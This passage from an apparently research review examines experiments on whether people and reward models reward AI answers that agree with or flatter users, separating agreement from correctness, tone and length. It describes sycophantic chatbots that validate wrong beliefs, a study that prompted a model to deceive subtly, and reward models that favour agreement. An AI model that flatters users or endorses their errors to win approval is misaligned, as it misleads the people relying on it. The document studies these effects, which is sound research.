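The raters also disagreed with each other. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by giving each unanimous decision a score of 1 and each two-to-one decision a score of two-thirds. After excluding ties and fully split votes, they found an average of 74.1% for the sycophancy pairs, while three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%. The reward models differed from the human majority on 40.6% of pairs, but these apparent errors are hard to interpret because even an excellent model can't predict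 a majority that is close to random.

The disagreement could come from random choice, but it could also come from raters' differing opinions on subjects such as modern art, which the task didn't ask about. Someone who dislikes modern art may enjoy an answer that calls it lazy, while an admirer may object. If the two reactions were equally common and strong, the average would be near 50% even if raters strongly preferred answers that matched their own opinions.

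The edits didn't isolate agreement from praise either. In a published example, the user asks about the health benefits of exercise without giving an opinion. The agreeable version calls the question "insightful" and tells the user they are "absolutely right to ask". Some raters may have disliked this gushing tone but still preferred answers that agreed with them. The rewrite instructions were also asymmetric, since one invited the model to add validation and the other told it to remove language. Any length difference this caused would not cancel out.

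### Rewriting an answer to be more receptive while it still disagrees

In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues changed an answer's manner and tried to keep its conclusion. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The 100 original replies, half written by Reddit users and half by AI models, all told the person they were in the wrong.

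A model rewrote each reply to be more receptive by hedging its claims, stressing points of agreement, acknowledging the person's perspective and using more positive wording. For example, a receptive reply might call the person's frustration understandable before explaining why their behaviour was wrong. The researchers used only pairs in which the rewrite scored clearly higher on an automatic measure of receptiveness, and they checked by hand that both versions reached the same conclusion.

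They recruited 200 people in the United States, each of whom judged five pairs. Participants first gave their own view of the conflict, then saw the two replies in random order and rated the quality of each from 1 to 7. They also said which reply the person would be more likely to listen to and which author they would prefer to ask for advice, both on a scale from −2 (definitely the original) to 2 (definitely the rewrite). The table shows the average preference for the receptive version, with 95% confidence intervals.

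| Outcome | Original by a Reddit user | Original by an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1.50 (1.33 to 1.67) | 0.13 (0.02 to 0.24) |
| Quality, estimated at equal length | 1.51 (1.32 to 1.69) | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) |
| Quality, among participants who thought the person was in the wrong | 1.66 (1.45 to 1.86) | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |
| More likely to be listened to | 1.00 (0.90 to 1.09) | 0.24 (0.14 to 0.34) |
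| Preferred source of advice | 0.99 (0.89 to 1.08) | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.30) |

The estimates at equal length come from a regression across the judgements:

rating difference = α + β × difference in word count + error

The differences in rating and length are both the rewrite minus the original. When the two versions have the same number of words, the term with β is zero, so the intercept α is the expected rating difference at equal length. The adjustment changed almost nothing because the lengths were already close. On average, the rewrites had 6.5 more words than the Reddit comments and 0.6 fewer than the AI replies. The regression adjusts only for length.

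The effect was much larger on Reddit comments partly because many of them were harsh to begin with. One comment in the wider dataset tells a parent to "Grow up and be a damn parent." The AI originals were on average 1.4 standard deviations more receptive than the human ones, and each additional standard deviation of receptiveness in the original reduced the preference for the rewrite by 0.35 points on the listening question. That would account for about 0.5 of the 0.76-point gap between the two groups on that question.

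Greater fluency may explain some of the rest. The experiment compared originals with a single rewrite, so it didn't remove the effect of replacing a Reddit user's prose with an AI model's. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that fluency may have changed. It probably changed less when an AI model had written the original, because the same model rewrote it. The effect for those answers is therefore a cleaner estimate, and it is only 0.13 points, about 2% of the quality scale's range. Rewriting the receptive version to be blunt again, as in RATE, would have helped separate the effect of receptiveness from that of fluency.

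The replies' conclusions may also have shifted slightly. The automatic check on the Reddit comments counted a softer verdict as unchanged if it still blamed the same person. But sympathy for that person doesn't seem to explain the large effect for Reddit comments, since the effect was at least as large among participants who thought the person was in the wrong. For AI replies, the estimated effect on quality in this subgroup is similar to the overall estimate, but its confidence interval includes zero.

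If people like answers that engage with their view, even when those answers disagree, a raw preference for agreeing answers may partly be a preference for engagement. The invented ratings below, out of 100, show how the two preferences can combine.

| | Agrees | Disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive | 70 | 62 |
| Curt | 64 | 54 |

If a chatbot were receptive when it agreed and curt when it disagreed, its agreeing answers would be rated 16 points higher than its disagreeing ones. With manner held equal, agreement raises ratings by only 8 points for receptive answers and 10 for curt ones. Making the disagreeing answers receptive would therefore halve the 16-point gap without changing their conclusions.

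Isley and colleagues tested only disagreeing replies, so their results don't show how people rate replies that agree. Their participants also judged advice to a stranger. Someone who has just learned that they were in the wrong themselves may care more or less about a polite explanation.

Telling a chatbot to change its manner can also change its conclusions. The researchers described each conflict to a model twice, once from the user's perspective and once in the third person, and compared how much it blamed the user. They scored each conflict 1 if the model blamed the user less in the user's version, 0 if it blamed the user more, and 0.5 if there was no difference, so an average of 0.5 means that the user's perspective had no overall effect. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its average from 0.47 to 0.56, and the same instruction raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to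 0.54. When each model wrote its answer first and then revised it to be more receptive, the averages were 0.48 for Claude and 0.50 for Gemini. Rewriting a finished answer is therefore safer for an experiment on manner.

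## Experiments that separate agreement from correctness

A researcher can reverse an opinion in an answer without making it false, but reversing the answer's position on a question of fact also changes whether it is correct. On a yes-or-no question of fact, whether the user is right determines whether agreeing is correct. Agreeing with the user who wrote 6 for 18 − 12 is correct, for example, but agreeing with the user who wrote 5 is not. An experiment therefore needs both users who are right and users who are wrong to separate the effect of agreement from that of correctness.

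### Two gaps and two unknowns

Suppose every answer starts with a rating of *b*, gains an agreement premium of *a* if it agrees with the user, and gains *c* if it is correct.

| | Answer agrees | Answer disagrees | Agree minus disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is right | b + a + c | b | a + c |
| User is wrong | b + a | b + c | a − c |

The average of the two gaps is a, the agreement premium. Half their difference (upper minus lower) is c, the value of being correct. In the invented ratings below, b is 50, a is 4 and c is 10.

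| | Answer agrees | Answer disagrees | Agree minus disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is right | 64 | 50 | 14 |
| User is wrong | 54 | 60 | −6 |

Averaging 14 and −6 gives an agreement premium of 4, and halving their difference gives a correctness premium of 10. Testing only users who are right would give an agreement premium of 14, which is more than three times too large, while testing only users who are wrong would give −6 and suggest that raters dislike agreement.

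Pooling users who are right with users who are wrong can still mix the effect of agreement with that of correctness. If agreement adds a points to a rating, correctness adds c, a share p of users is right, and half the answers in each group agree with the user, the pooled gap between agreeing and disagreeing answers is a + (2p − 1)c. With a = 4, c = 10 and 80% of users right, the gap is 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10 points, of which only 4 come from agreement. To isolate the effect of agreement, the analysis should calculate the gap separately for each group and average the two with equal weight, however common each kind of user is. The same algebra works for votes, with log-odds in place of ratings.

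### If agreement is worth more in a correct answer

The value of agreement may depend on whether the answer is correct. Suppose agreement adds 10 points to a correct answer but only 4 to a wrong one, because the error makes the agreement less pleasing. Users who are right now rate the agreeing answer 70 and the disagreeing answer 50, while users who are wrong still rate them 54 and 60. The gaps are 20 and −6, and their average is 7. This is the correct average of the two effects of agreement, but it overstates the effect for wrong answers and understates it for correct ones.

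These four ratings don't prove that the premium varies, however. They would be the same if agreement always added 7 points, correctness always added 13, and users who were right rated everything 3 points higher. Those users might rate more generously because they know the subject better or had easier questions.

A question with more than two possible answers can help because an AI can then give a wrong answer that doesn't agree with the user's wrong answer. For example, if a user writes that 18 − 12 is 5, the AI could answer 7. That answer would get a rating of 50 if the premium varies, and 47 if users who are right are simply more generous. Comparing the ratings of 5 and 7 also measures the effect of agreement when both answers are wrong, provided that raters consider the two mistakes equally bad.

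### The misconception experiment

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested how often people and reward models prefer an answer that supports a false belief. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from a set of trick questions and a podcast on health myths. GPT-4 suggested the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability that the chatbot Claude 2 assigned to each being true. "Sound can travel through a vacuum" was among the easiest, and "the sun is yellow when viewed from space" was among the hardest.

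Each misconception had three kinds of answer:

- a short correction written by a person, such as "That seems wrong to me."
- a paragraph by a language model explaining why the user was wrong
- a paragraph by the same model defending the misconception.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a paragraph defending a misconception higher than a one-sentence correction for 95% of misconceptions. The defence was longer and more detailed, which may explain much of this result. The model usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the defence, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the defence higher 45% of the time.

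Five crowdworkers also compared the defence of each misconception with its explained correction, for a total of 1,330 judgements. They weren't allowed to look anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

These results don't measure the agreement premium, for two reasons. First, the crowdworkers hadn't voiced the misconceptions, so the defences agreed with an imaginary user and not necessarily with them. Second, the defences were unusually persuasive. The researchers told the model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 versions of each defence, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The corrections didn't go through this selection. A crowdworker who chose a defence had probably been convinced by it, which is different from enjoying being agreed with.

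Some of the hardest items are also debatable, such as the claim that human diets have become worse because of processed and junk food. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some statements on the list may be true, and in those cases a vote for the defence would favour the accurate answer.

The experiment includes only wrong users, so its results combine a − c from the algebra above with the advantage that the defence gained from being persuasive. They can't show how large a, c or that advantage is separately. The missing half of the experiment would show raters the same pairs of paragraphs under a prompt from a user who believes the truth. The persuasive paragraph would then disagree with the user.

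Suppose, with invented numbers, that a persuasive falsehood wins 40% of votes when the user believes it and 30% when the user doesn't. The agreeing answer then wins 40% in the first case and 70% in the second, which are log-odds of −0.41 and 0.85. Their average, 0.22, is the agreement premium, enough to raise a win rate from 50% to about 55%. Persuasiveness helps the agreeing answer under one prompt and the disagreeing answer under the other, so its effect cancels out in the average. If the falsehood won equally often under both prompts, the premium would be zero, whatever that win rate was.

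### Both halves of the design with reward models

Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to factual questions. Each question appeared both with a right suggestion and with a wrong one, so differences in difficulty between questions can't distort the comparison. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the user's answer, and the values of a and c, in log-odds, that those rates imply.

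| Reward model | User is right | User is wrong | Agreement (a) | Correctness (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 95.9% | 23.7% | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.3% | 30.8% | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84.0% | 43.1% | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.6% | 58.3% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| DeBERTa | 60.2% | 63.3% | 0.5 | −0.1 |

Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted the fewest wrong suggestions because it gave more weight to correctness, even though its agreement premium is larger than those of the other two Skywork models. The rate at which a model accepts wrong suggestions, a common measure of sycophancy, therefore reflects both the weight it gives to correctness and the weight it gives to agreement. DeBERTa's near-zero value for correctness fits the earlier suspicion that almost any added text may change its choices.

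The values of a and c are rough. The questions had several possible answers, so treating all the alternatives to the user's answer as one makes a too small. Assuming four options for every question raises every agreement premium, but Skywork-Qwen-8B still has the largest premium of the three Skywork models. Using only questions that each model could already answer probably makes c too large.

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the preference for agreement by deleting one direction from each model's internal representation of the text. They couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. The models' representations seem to mix agreement with signals useful for judging answers.

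### When the rater holds the belief

When human raters hold the belief themselves, a researcher has to ask them a factual question, sort them by whether they got it right, and then have them rate an answer. As with opinions, the measured value of *a* then includes sincere judgements of accuracy. Raters who are wrong give credit to answers that repeat their mistake, and they can't reward a correct answer for being correct unless they learn the truth.

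Telling people the truth before they judge should remove this credit. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, compared conditions with and without such feedback, using simple computer-generated advisers. In one task without feedback, participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, received advice and answered again. The researchers kept the task just hard enough for participants to be right about 71% of the time. They then designed two advisers who were equally accurate but agreed with participants at different rates:

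| Adviser | Agrees when participant is right | Agrees when participant is wrong | Agrees overall | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | 84% | 61% | 77% | 71% |
| Less agreeable | 66% | 17% | 52% | 71% |

An adviser is correct when it agrees with someone who is right or contradicts someone who is wrong. People are right in 71% of cases. The more agreeable adviser agrees with them in 84% of those cases and contradicts them in 39% of the rest, so it is correct 71% of the time (0.71 × 84% + 0.29 × 39%). The less agreeable adviser is equally accurate, but it contradicts people more often both when they are right and when they are wrong.

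After trying both advisers, participants chose the more agreeable one 61% of the time (confidence interval 57% to 65%). The advice consisted only of a choice of box, so length, tone and praise can't explain the preference.

In a similar task about the dates of historical events, participants chose the more agreeable adviser 63% of the time without feedback and 52% with it. This drop would fit the idea that people like agreement mainly because they take it as a sign of accuracy, but it could be due to chance. Feedback made a larger difference when participants had to choose between an adviser whose estimates stayed close to their own and one whose estimates stayed close to the truth. Without feedback they split almost evenly, and with feedback they chose the agreeable adviser 17% of the time.

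Treating agreement as a sign of accuracy can be reasonable. If participants are right 71% of the time, an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time will agree with them in about 63% of cases, while one who is right 60% of the time will agree in about 54%. The inference fails when an adviser adjusts its advice to the user's opinion, as a sycophantic chatbot does.

These experiments measured which adviser people chose, not how they rated an answer. Few experiments collect ratings of AI answers both from people who are right and from people who are wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes close. Students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed four of them with an assistant built on GPT-4.5: two they had confidently got right and two they had confidently got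 wrong. In every condition the assistant agreed with them on two of the four, but it was correct on all four, two or none, depending on the condition. In a fifth conversation it always disagreed.

At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow the AI's advice in a real situation, and how often it had been wrong. The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 in the second did not.

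| Average rating | Correct on four | Correct on two | Correct on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would follow its advice, with feedback | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Would follow its advice, without feedback | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| How often it was wrong, with feedback | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| How often it was wrong, without feedback | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The assistant agreed equally often in every condition, so agreement can't explain these differences. With feedback, raters scored an assistant that was correct on all four questions 1.6 points higher than one that was correct on none. Without feedback, the difference was 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Raters who never learn the correct answers may therefore give correctness little weight, so agreement could affect their ratings more. The experiment can't measure that effect because the amount of agreement never varied. Ratings after each conversation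 would have filled all four cells of the table of right and wrong users.

Conversation also gives the assistant more opportunity than a finished answer does to change people's minds before they rate it. On the first four questions without feedback, an assistant that was always correct persuaded students to switch 83% of the time when it disagreed with them, and one that was always wrong persuaded them 53% of the time. Many students therefore no longer disagreed with the assistant by the time they rated it. Researchers would need to record beliefs before and after the conversation to know whether a rating came from someone who still disagreed with the assistant or someone it had persuaded.

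Students may have had some ability to recognise the truth without feedback. Across both experiments, an assistant that disagreed with students in the first conversation persuaded them 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. But the students who heard a true argument were those who had answered wrongly, and they may have had weaker reasons for their answers. On the questions where students had been least confident, Jones and colleagues found no advantage for true arguments over false ones.

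Other experiments have recorded people's beliefs but have not tested every combination of agreement and correctness. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people judged factual claims before and after reading an AI answer. The answers were always correct, so the AI agreed only with people who were right. Participants did not rate the answers, but even if they had, comparing the ratings of people who were right with those of people who were wrong could not have separated the effect of agreement from other differences between the two groups.

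In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people chose a diagnosis for a described patient, and an AI voice then confirmed or contradicted it. Participants changed their choice in 1.2% of cases when the AI confirmed it and 45.7% when the AI contradicted it. The researchers didn't define any diagnosis as correct, so users who were right can't be separated from those who were wrong.

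Existing data might fill some gaps. Some of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, such as working out a tax bill, had a correct answer. Splitting the ratings of those conversations by whether the participant's initial leaning was right, and by how far the chatbot agreed with it, would come close to the full design. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' validity labels allow a similar split of votes on ordinary prompts, though without random assignment.

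### Adding praise to a correct answer

The effect of praise can be isolated without this algebra, because a compliment can be added to any answer without changing whether it is correct. In two examples from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, a user who is right about 18 − 12 gets the answer 6, either alone or after the sentence "That's a truly insightful question." Comparing ratings of such pairs when users are right and when they are wrong would show whether praise makes a correction easier to accept. The paper, however, uses such examples to study models' behaviour, not people's ratings.

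*The Decision to Verify* (2026) compared a warm chatbot with a plain one, each giving both correct and incorrect answers. People agreed more with the warm chatbot whether the answer was correct or incorrect, but the increase was statistically significant only for incorrect answers. This doesn't establish that warmth matters more when the answer is wrong, since the two increases may not differ significantly. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of praise on ratings, because warmth is broader than praise and accepting an answer isn't the same as rating it highly.

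Many conversations in which people want reassurance have no correct answer that an experiment could hold fixed. Cheng (2025) makes this point about personal and social questions, giving the example of a user who writes, "I think I did something wrong". Reassuring this user means contradicting what they believe, while agreeing with them may hurt. An experiment that coded only agreement with the stated belief would count a preference for reassurance as a preference for being contradicted.

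## Trials that assign people to more or less agreeable assistants

Researchers can't write a reply in advance to a participant's account of a quarrel with a friend, so conversation trials let each participant talk to a live assistant. The researchers vary the assistant's instructions. For example, half of the participants might discuss the four-day week with an assistant that supports whatever they say, and half with one that judges their arguments on their merits. Participants are assigned at random, so any difference in ratings beyond chance must come from the instructions. These assistants respond to whatever opinion the user expresses, unlike the chatbots in the experiment by Eder and colleagues, which argued for an assigned side.

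Participants both use and rate the assistant, and they usually rate replies to opinions they really hold. This is realistic, but it makes agreement hard to isolate. Researchers usually instruct the model through a system prompt, a text that it receives before the conversation and that the user doesn't see. An instruction to be supportive can also make replies warmer or more confident and cause the model to omit useful objections. Only some of these changes result from agreeing and so belong to its total effect. If researchers also tell the less agreeable assistant to give short answers, the difference in ratings combines the effect of agreement with that of the length instruction.

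Some trials give each person one assistant, which they can judge only against the chatbots they already know. Others give each person several assistants in turn. This keeps differences in how generously people rate from affecting the comparison, but an ordinary assistant may seem cold after an effusive one.

### Varying agreement and compliments separately

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 Americans each discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. Every version began with a neutral overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Two adaptive versions then supported that opinion, stressing only benefits to supporters and only risks to sceptics, while two consistent versions kept giving both sides. One version of each kind praised the participant warmly, and the other stayed neutral and professional. Participants then answered questions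 on 7-point scales.

Agreement and compliments interacted in their effect on perceived authenticity, which measured whether the replies seemed sincere.

| | Adapts to the user's opinion | Keeps giving both sides | Effect of adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 | −0.48 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 | +0.38 |

Agreement made the complimentary chatbot seem less sincere and the neutral one more sincere. These effects nearly cancel out, so a trial that varied only agreement could have found no effect. The difference between the two effects is statistically significant, but judging by the standard errors, neither effect would probably be significant on its own.

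Participants' comments fit this pattern. One participant who used the neutral, adaptive chatbot thought it agreed because "I was making good points". Among those who used the complimentary, adaptive chatbot, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man".

Sun and Wang also conclude that complimentary chatbots lose trust when they adapt, but their evidence is indirect. They don't report average trust for the four versions. Instead, they estimate how much of the effect on trust passes through particular feelings. Participants felt less irritation and resistance towards adaptive chatbots (2.09, versus 2.75 for consistent ones), which raised trust in the chatbot's competence by an estimated 0.25 points. The authenticity results imply a loss of only about 0.09 points for the complimentary chatbot and a gain of about 0.07 for the neutral one. Taken at face value, these figures suggest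 that even the complimentary chatbot may have gained trust overall by agreeing. Participants also rated their feelings and their trust in the same questionnaire, so a general liking for the chatbot could explain the link between the two.

The trial didn't completely separate agreement from praise. The prompt for compliments suggested the phrase "You're absolutely right!", which expresses agreement, so a chatbot could agree emphatically and then present both sides. The prompt for neutral versions asked for concise, professional language, so the two versions differed in more than praise. Participants also barely noticed the difference in manner, rating the complimentary versions 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. Sun and Wang report this gap as significant, but with a standard error of 0.11 for each average, it could easily be chance.

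### Comparing both directions with the default

Naveed and Fain compared four versions of an assistant in a trial of 200 people. The default version was GPT-5.4-mini with no added instructions, so the trial can show whether people want more agreement than a chatbot already offers. The other three had added instructions. The objective version pushed back on errors and changed its position only if the user gave it a reason. The soft-sycophantic version affirmed the user's view before gently raising any concerns, and the hard-sycophantic version was instructed never to contradict the user.

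Naveed and Fain also ran all four versions on benchmarks, which show how far each prompt changed the model's behaviour. The last two rows of the table give adjusted differences from the default on a 1-to-5 scale, calculated from the paper's comparisons with the objective version.

| | Objective | Default | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 50% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
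| Accepts the user's framing | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Correct after repeated pressure to change its answer | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| Respect | −0.78 | 0 | −0.07 | +0.03 |
| Satisfaction | −0.64 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.12 |

In one benchmark of opinion questions, the objective version agreed with the user's stated view 54.8% of the time, the default 71.7% and the hard-sycophantic version 89.5%. Agreement rose about as much from the objective version to the default (17 percentage points) as from the default to the hard-sycophantic version (18 points), but only the first increase came with better ratings. Participants also trusted the default 0.52 points more than the objective version. Ratings did not differ significantly between the default and either of the two sycophantic versions.

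Satisfaction with the default already averaged 4.41 out of 5, so the rating scale may not capture all of any further gain. The confidence intervals for the comparisons with the objective version extend about 0.25 to 0.3 points on either side. If the comparisons with the default are about as uncertain, the trial could have missed a gain of 0.1 points.

The objective version's low ratings cannot be attributed to disagreement alone. Its prompt also asked for brevity, little praise and open admission of uncertainty, while the soft-sycophantic prompt asked for a confident tone and few expressions of doubt. The two versions therefore differed by design in length and hedging as well as agreement.

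In a second trial, 198 other people used the same four versions to get feedback on two emails they had written. Naveed and Fain had a language model grade the emails but didn't collect ratings of the assistants. The final emails were about equally good with every version, so there is no sign that the objective version gave worse help.

### Adding sycophancy to a chatbot that is already sycophantic

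Conlon and Schwardmann provide the most precise estimate of the effect of making an assistant more agreeable than its default. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, and in two-thirds of cases they discussed their initial leaning with a chatbot before deciding.

The chatbot used either a baseline prompt that imitated products such as ChatGPT, or the same prompt with an added instruction to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The instruction raised the share of arguments that supported the participant's leaning from 62% to 77%. It also raised the agreement and flattery scores in all 30 tasks.

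Every participant used both versions. After each conversation, they rated how useful and enjoyable it was from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted the same chatbot again. For a random 1% of participants, one of these choices determined which chatbot they used in a later conversation, so everyone had a reason to choose honestly.

| | Overall average | Effect of added sycophancy (95% interval) | Effect of using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
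|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.52 | −0.07 (−0.10 to −0.03) | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment | 3.51 | −0.03 (−0.06 to −0.005) | +0.12 |
| Wants the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points (−3.1 to 0.1) | +5.3 points |

Added sycophancy slightly lowered all three measures, although the fall in reuse, about 0.07 in log-odds, could be due to chance. The intervals are narrow enough to rule out any sizeable gain, and averages were near the middle of the scale, so participants could have given much higher ratings. Switching to the newer model had a larger effect than the sycophancy instruction on every measure.

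The instruction that made the chatbot more sycophantic also led it to state fewer facts and, in tasks with a correct answer, to give that answer less often. Participants may therefore have disliked the loss of information rather than the extra agreement. For example, if agreement raised usefulness by 0.05 points and the missing information lowered it by 0.12, the total would be the observed −0.07. These two figures are hypothetical, and many other combinations would fit equally well.

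Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation they like best. Their baseline was more sycophantic than 73.5% of the 102 other models they tested. But they didn't test a version less sycophantic than the baseline, so their ratings can't show whether people would have preferred it.

### Endorsement in personal conflicts

People rated agreement clearly higher when the subject was their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their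 own with an assistant that took one of these two approaches.

The table shows how much affirmation raised each rating on a 7-point scale.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, label varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Would return for advice | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
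| Trust in the adviser's integrity | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. In the live chat, the gain in quality is 0.46 points (confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66), or about 8% of the scale's range.

The first experiment varied tone separately from endorsement. Approving and disapproving replies could each be either warm, informal and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect of its own on any of the ratings, so warmth alone is unlikely to explain why people preferred affirmation.

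Tone did change the effect of affirmation on trust in the adviser's integrity, by −0.57 points, though the confidence interval only just excludes zero. If the 0.61 in the table describes the neutral replies, as is usual in this kind of regression, affirmation raised this trust by only about 0.04 when the reply was warm. That resembles Sun and Wang's result, where agreement seemed less sincere when it came with compliments.

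In the second experiment, participants read the neutral replies and were told, sometimes falsely, that a person or an AI had written them. The human label raised perceived quality by 0.64 points, similar to the gains from affirmation. The label didn't significantly change how far affirmation shifted participants' judgements of their own behaviour.

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. Their estimates therefore describe the largest of the possible contrasts, like the 12-point premium in the earlier four-day-week example. The replies also differed in substance, since affirming ones were less likely to consider the other person's perspective. In the live chat, the affirming assistant endorsed users about as often as leading commercial chatbots do, so the trial compared ordinary levels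 of affirmation with much lower ones.

### Choosing between three assistants

In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people described a personal situation and discussed it for three turns with each of three unlabelled assistants, in random order. The sycophantic assistant supported their view, the neutral one offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and the challenging one questioned their reasoning. Participants then chose the assistant they most wanted to keep talking to.

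People chose the sycophantic assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. The reported test statistic implies that the neutral and challenging assistants received 25.0% and 20.4% of the choices, but does not identify which received the larger share. If people had chosen between only the sycophantic and neutral assistants, the sycophantic one would have won at least 54.6% of the time, even if everyone who had chosen the challenging assistant switched to the neutral one. If those people had instead split in the same proportions as everyone else, as the extension of the Bradley-Terry model to three options assumes, it would have won 69% to 73% of the time. Its advantage over the neutral assistant in log-odds is between 0.8 and 1.0 under that assumption, and at least about 0.2 without it.

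People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely to say that it understood them best. The share who said their choice gave the most useful advice didn't differ significantly between the three groups. In a separate trial with 391 people, participants rated the sycophantic assistant 0.73 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for esteem support (validation and recognition of their strengths) and 0.54 higher for emotional support. For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was only 0.07 and could be due to chance.

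The preference for sycophancy also lasted through a three-week trial with 1,364 people, some of whom had no assistant. Participants consistently found conversations with the sycophantic assistant more helpful than those with the neutral or challenging one. They also felt more understood by it, and this feeling grew over time. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering or had done something unwise, so the result may not apply to ordinary questions.

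All three assistants had identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, which makes this a cleaner comparison than the one by Naveed and Fain. But the neutral assistant needed a second call to the model to remove validating language from each draft. The rewriting experiments showed that such an edit can also change length and polish. The edit probably also made the neutral assistant less affirming than an ordinary chatbot.

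### Length, hedging and accuracy in the trials

No trial kept all three equal.

| Trial | Length | Hedging | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Wang | Conversations varied; neutral versions had instructions to be concise | Not measured | Same source material for all versions, but accuracy not measured |
| Naveed and Fain | Objective version had instructions to be brief | Objective version admitted doubt; soft-sycophantic version minimised it | Measured on benchmarks, not in the rated conversations |
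| Conlon and Schwardmann | Both prompts asked for about two sentences per reply | Not measured | Measured; correct answers were rarer with added sycophancy |
| Cheng and colleagues | No reply lengths in the main article | Not measured, though one experiment varied tone | No objective answer; in imagined conflicts, disapproval matched the Reddit verdict |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Same style instructions, but no reply lengths in the main article | Same style instructions, but not measured | No objective answer |

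The affirming replies in personal conflicts may therefore owe some of their advantage to length or confidence.

### Whether the premium levels off

The results conflict less when arranged by how agreeable each assistant was compared with an ordinary chatbot. In the table, positive figures favour the more agreeable assistant, and percentages are percentages of the rating scale's range.

| Comparison | Position relative to the default | Result |
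|---|---|---|
| Disapproving and affirming (Cheng and colleagues, live chat) | From below it to about its level | Quality +8% |
| Objective and default (Naveed and Fain) | From below it to the default | Satisfaction +16% |
| Neutral and sycophantic (Ibrahim and colleagues) | From probably below it to probably above it | Sycophantic assistant preferred |
| Default and hard-sycophantic (Naveed and Fain) | From the default upwards | Satisfaction −3%, not significant |
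| Baseline and more sycophantic (Conlon and Schwardmann) | From about the default upwards | Usefulness −2%, enjoyment −1% |

Ratings rise as an assistant's agreeableness approaches the default level and stop rising beyond it. One reason to expect this is that, if ratings peak at some level of agreeableness, training chatbots on ratings should push the default towards that peak, where small changes make little difference. Suppose a rating falls by 0.02 times the square of the distance from the peak. Moving one step away then lowers the rating by 0.02 points, and moving four steps lowers it by 0.32. A trial that starts at the peak and adds a little sycophancy would find almost no effect, even though people would clearly mind a much less agreeable chatbot.

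In these trials, the overall effect of the instructions on ratings levels off. Raters may still value additional agreement, but the missing information and apparent insincerity that come with it may lower ratings by as much as the agreement raises them. The direct effect of additional agreement could therefore still be positive when its total effect is zero.

Another possible explanation is that people penalise disagreement but don't reward agreement. The default assistant rarely disagrees strongly, so making it more agreeable would do little to raise its ratings. Several results fit this idea. The objective and disapproving assistants both contradicted people and got the lowest ratings in their trials. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on three experiments in which participants saw disagreeable chatbots as highly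 biased and sycophantic ones as unbiased. In the PARETO ratings, readers' approval fell much more from a balanced answer to an opposing one than from an agreeing answer to a balanced one.

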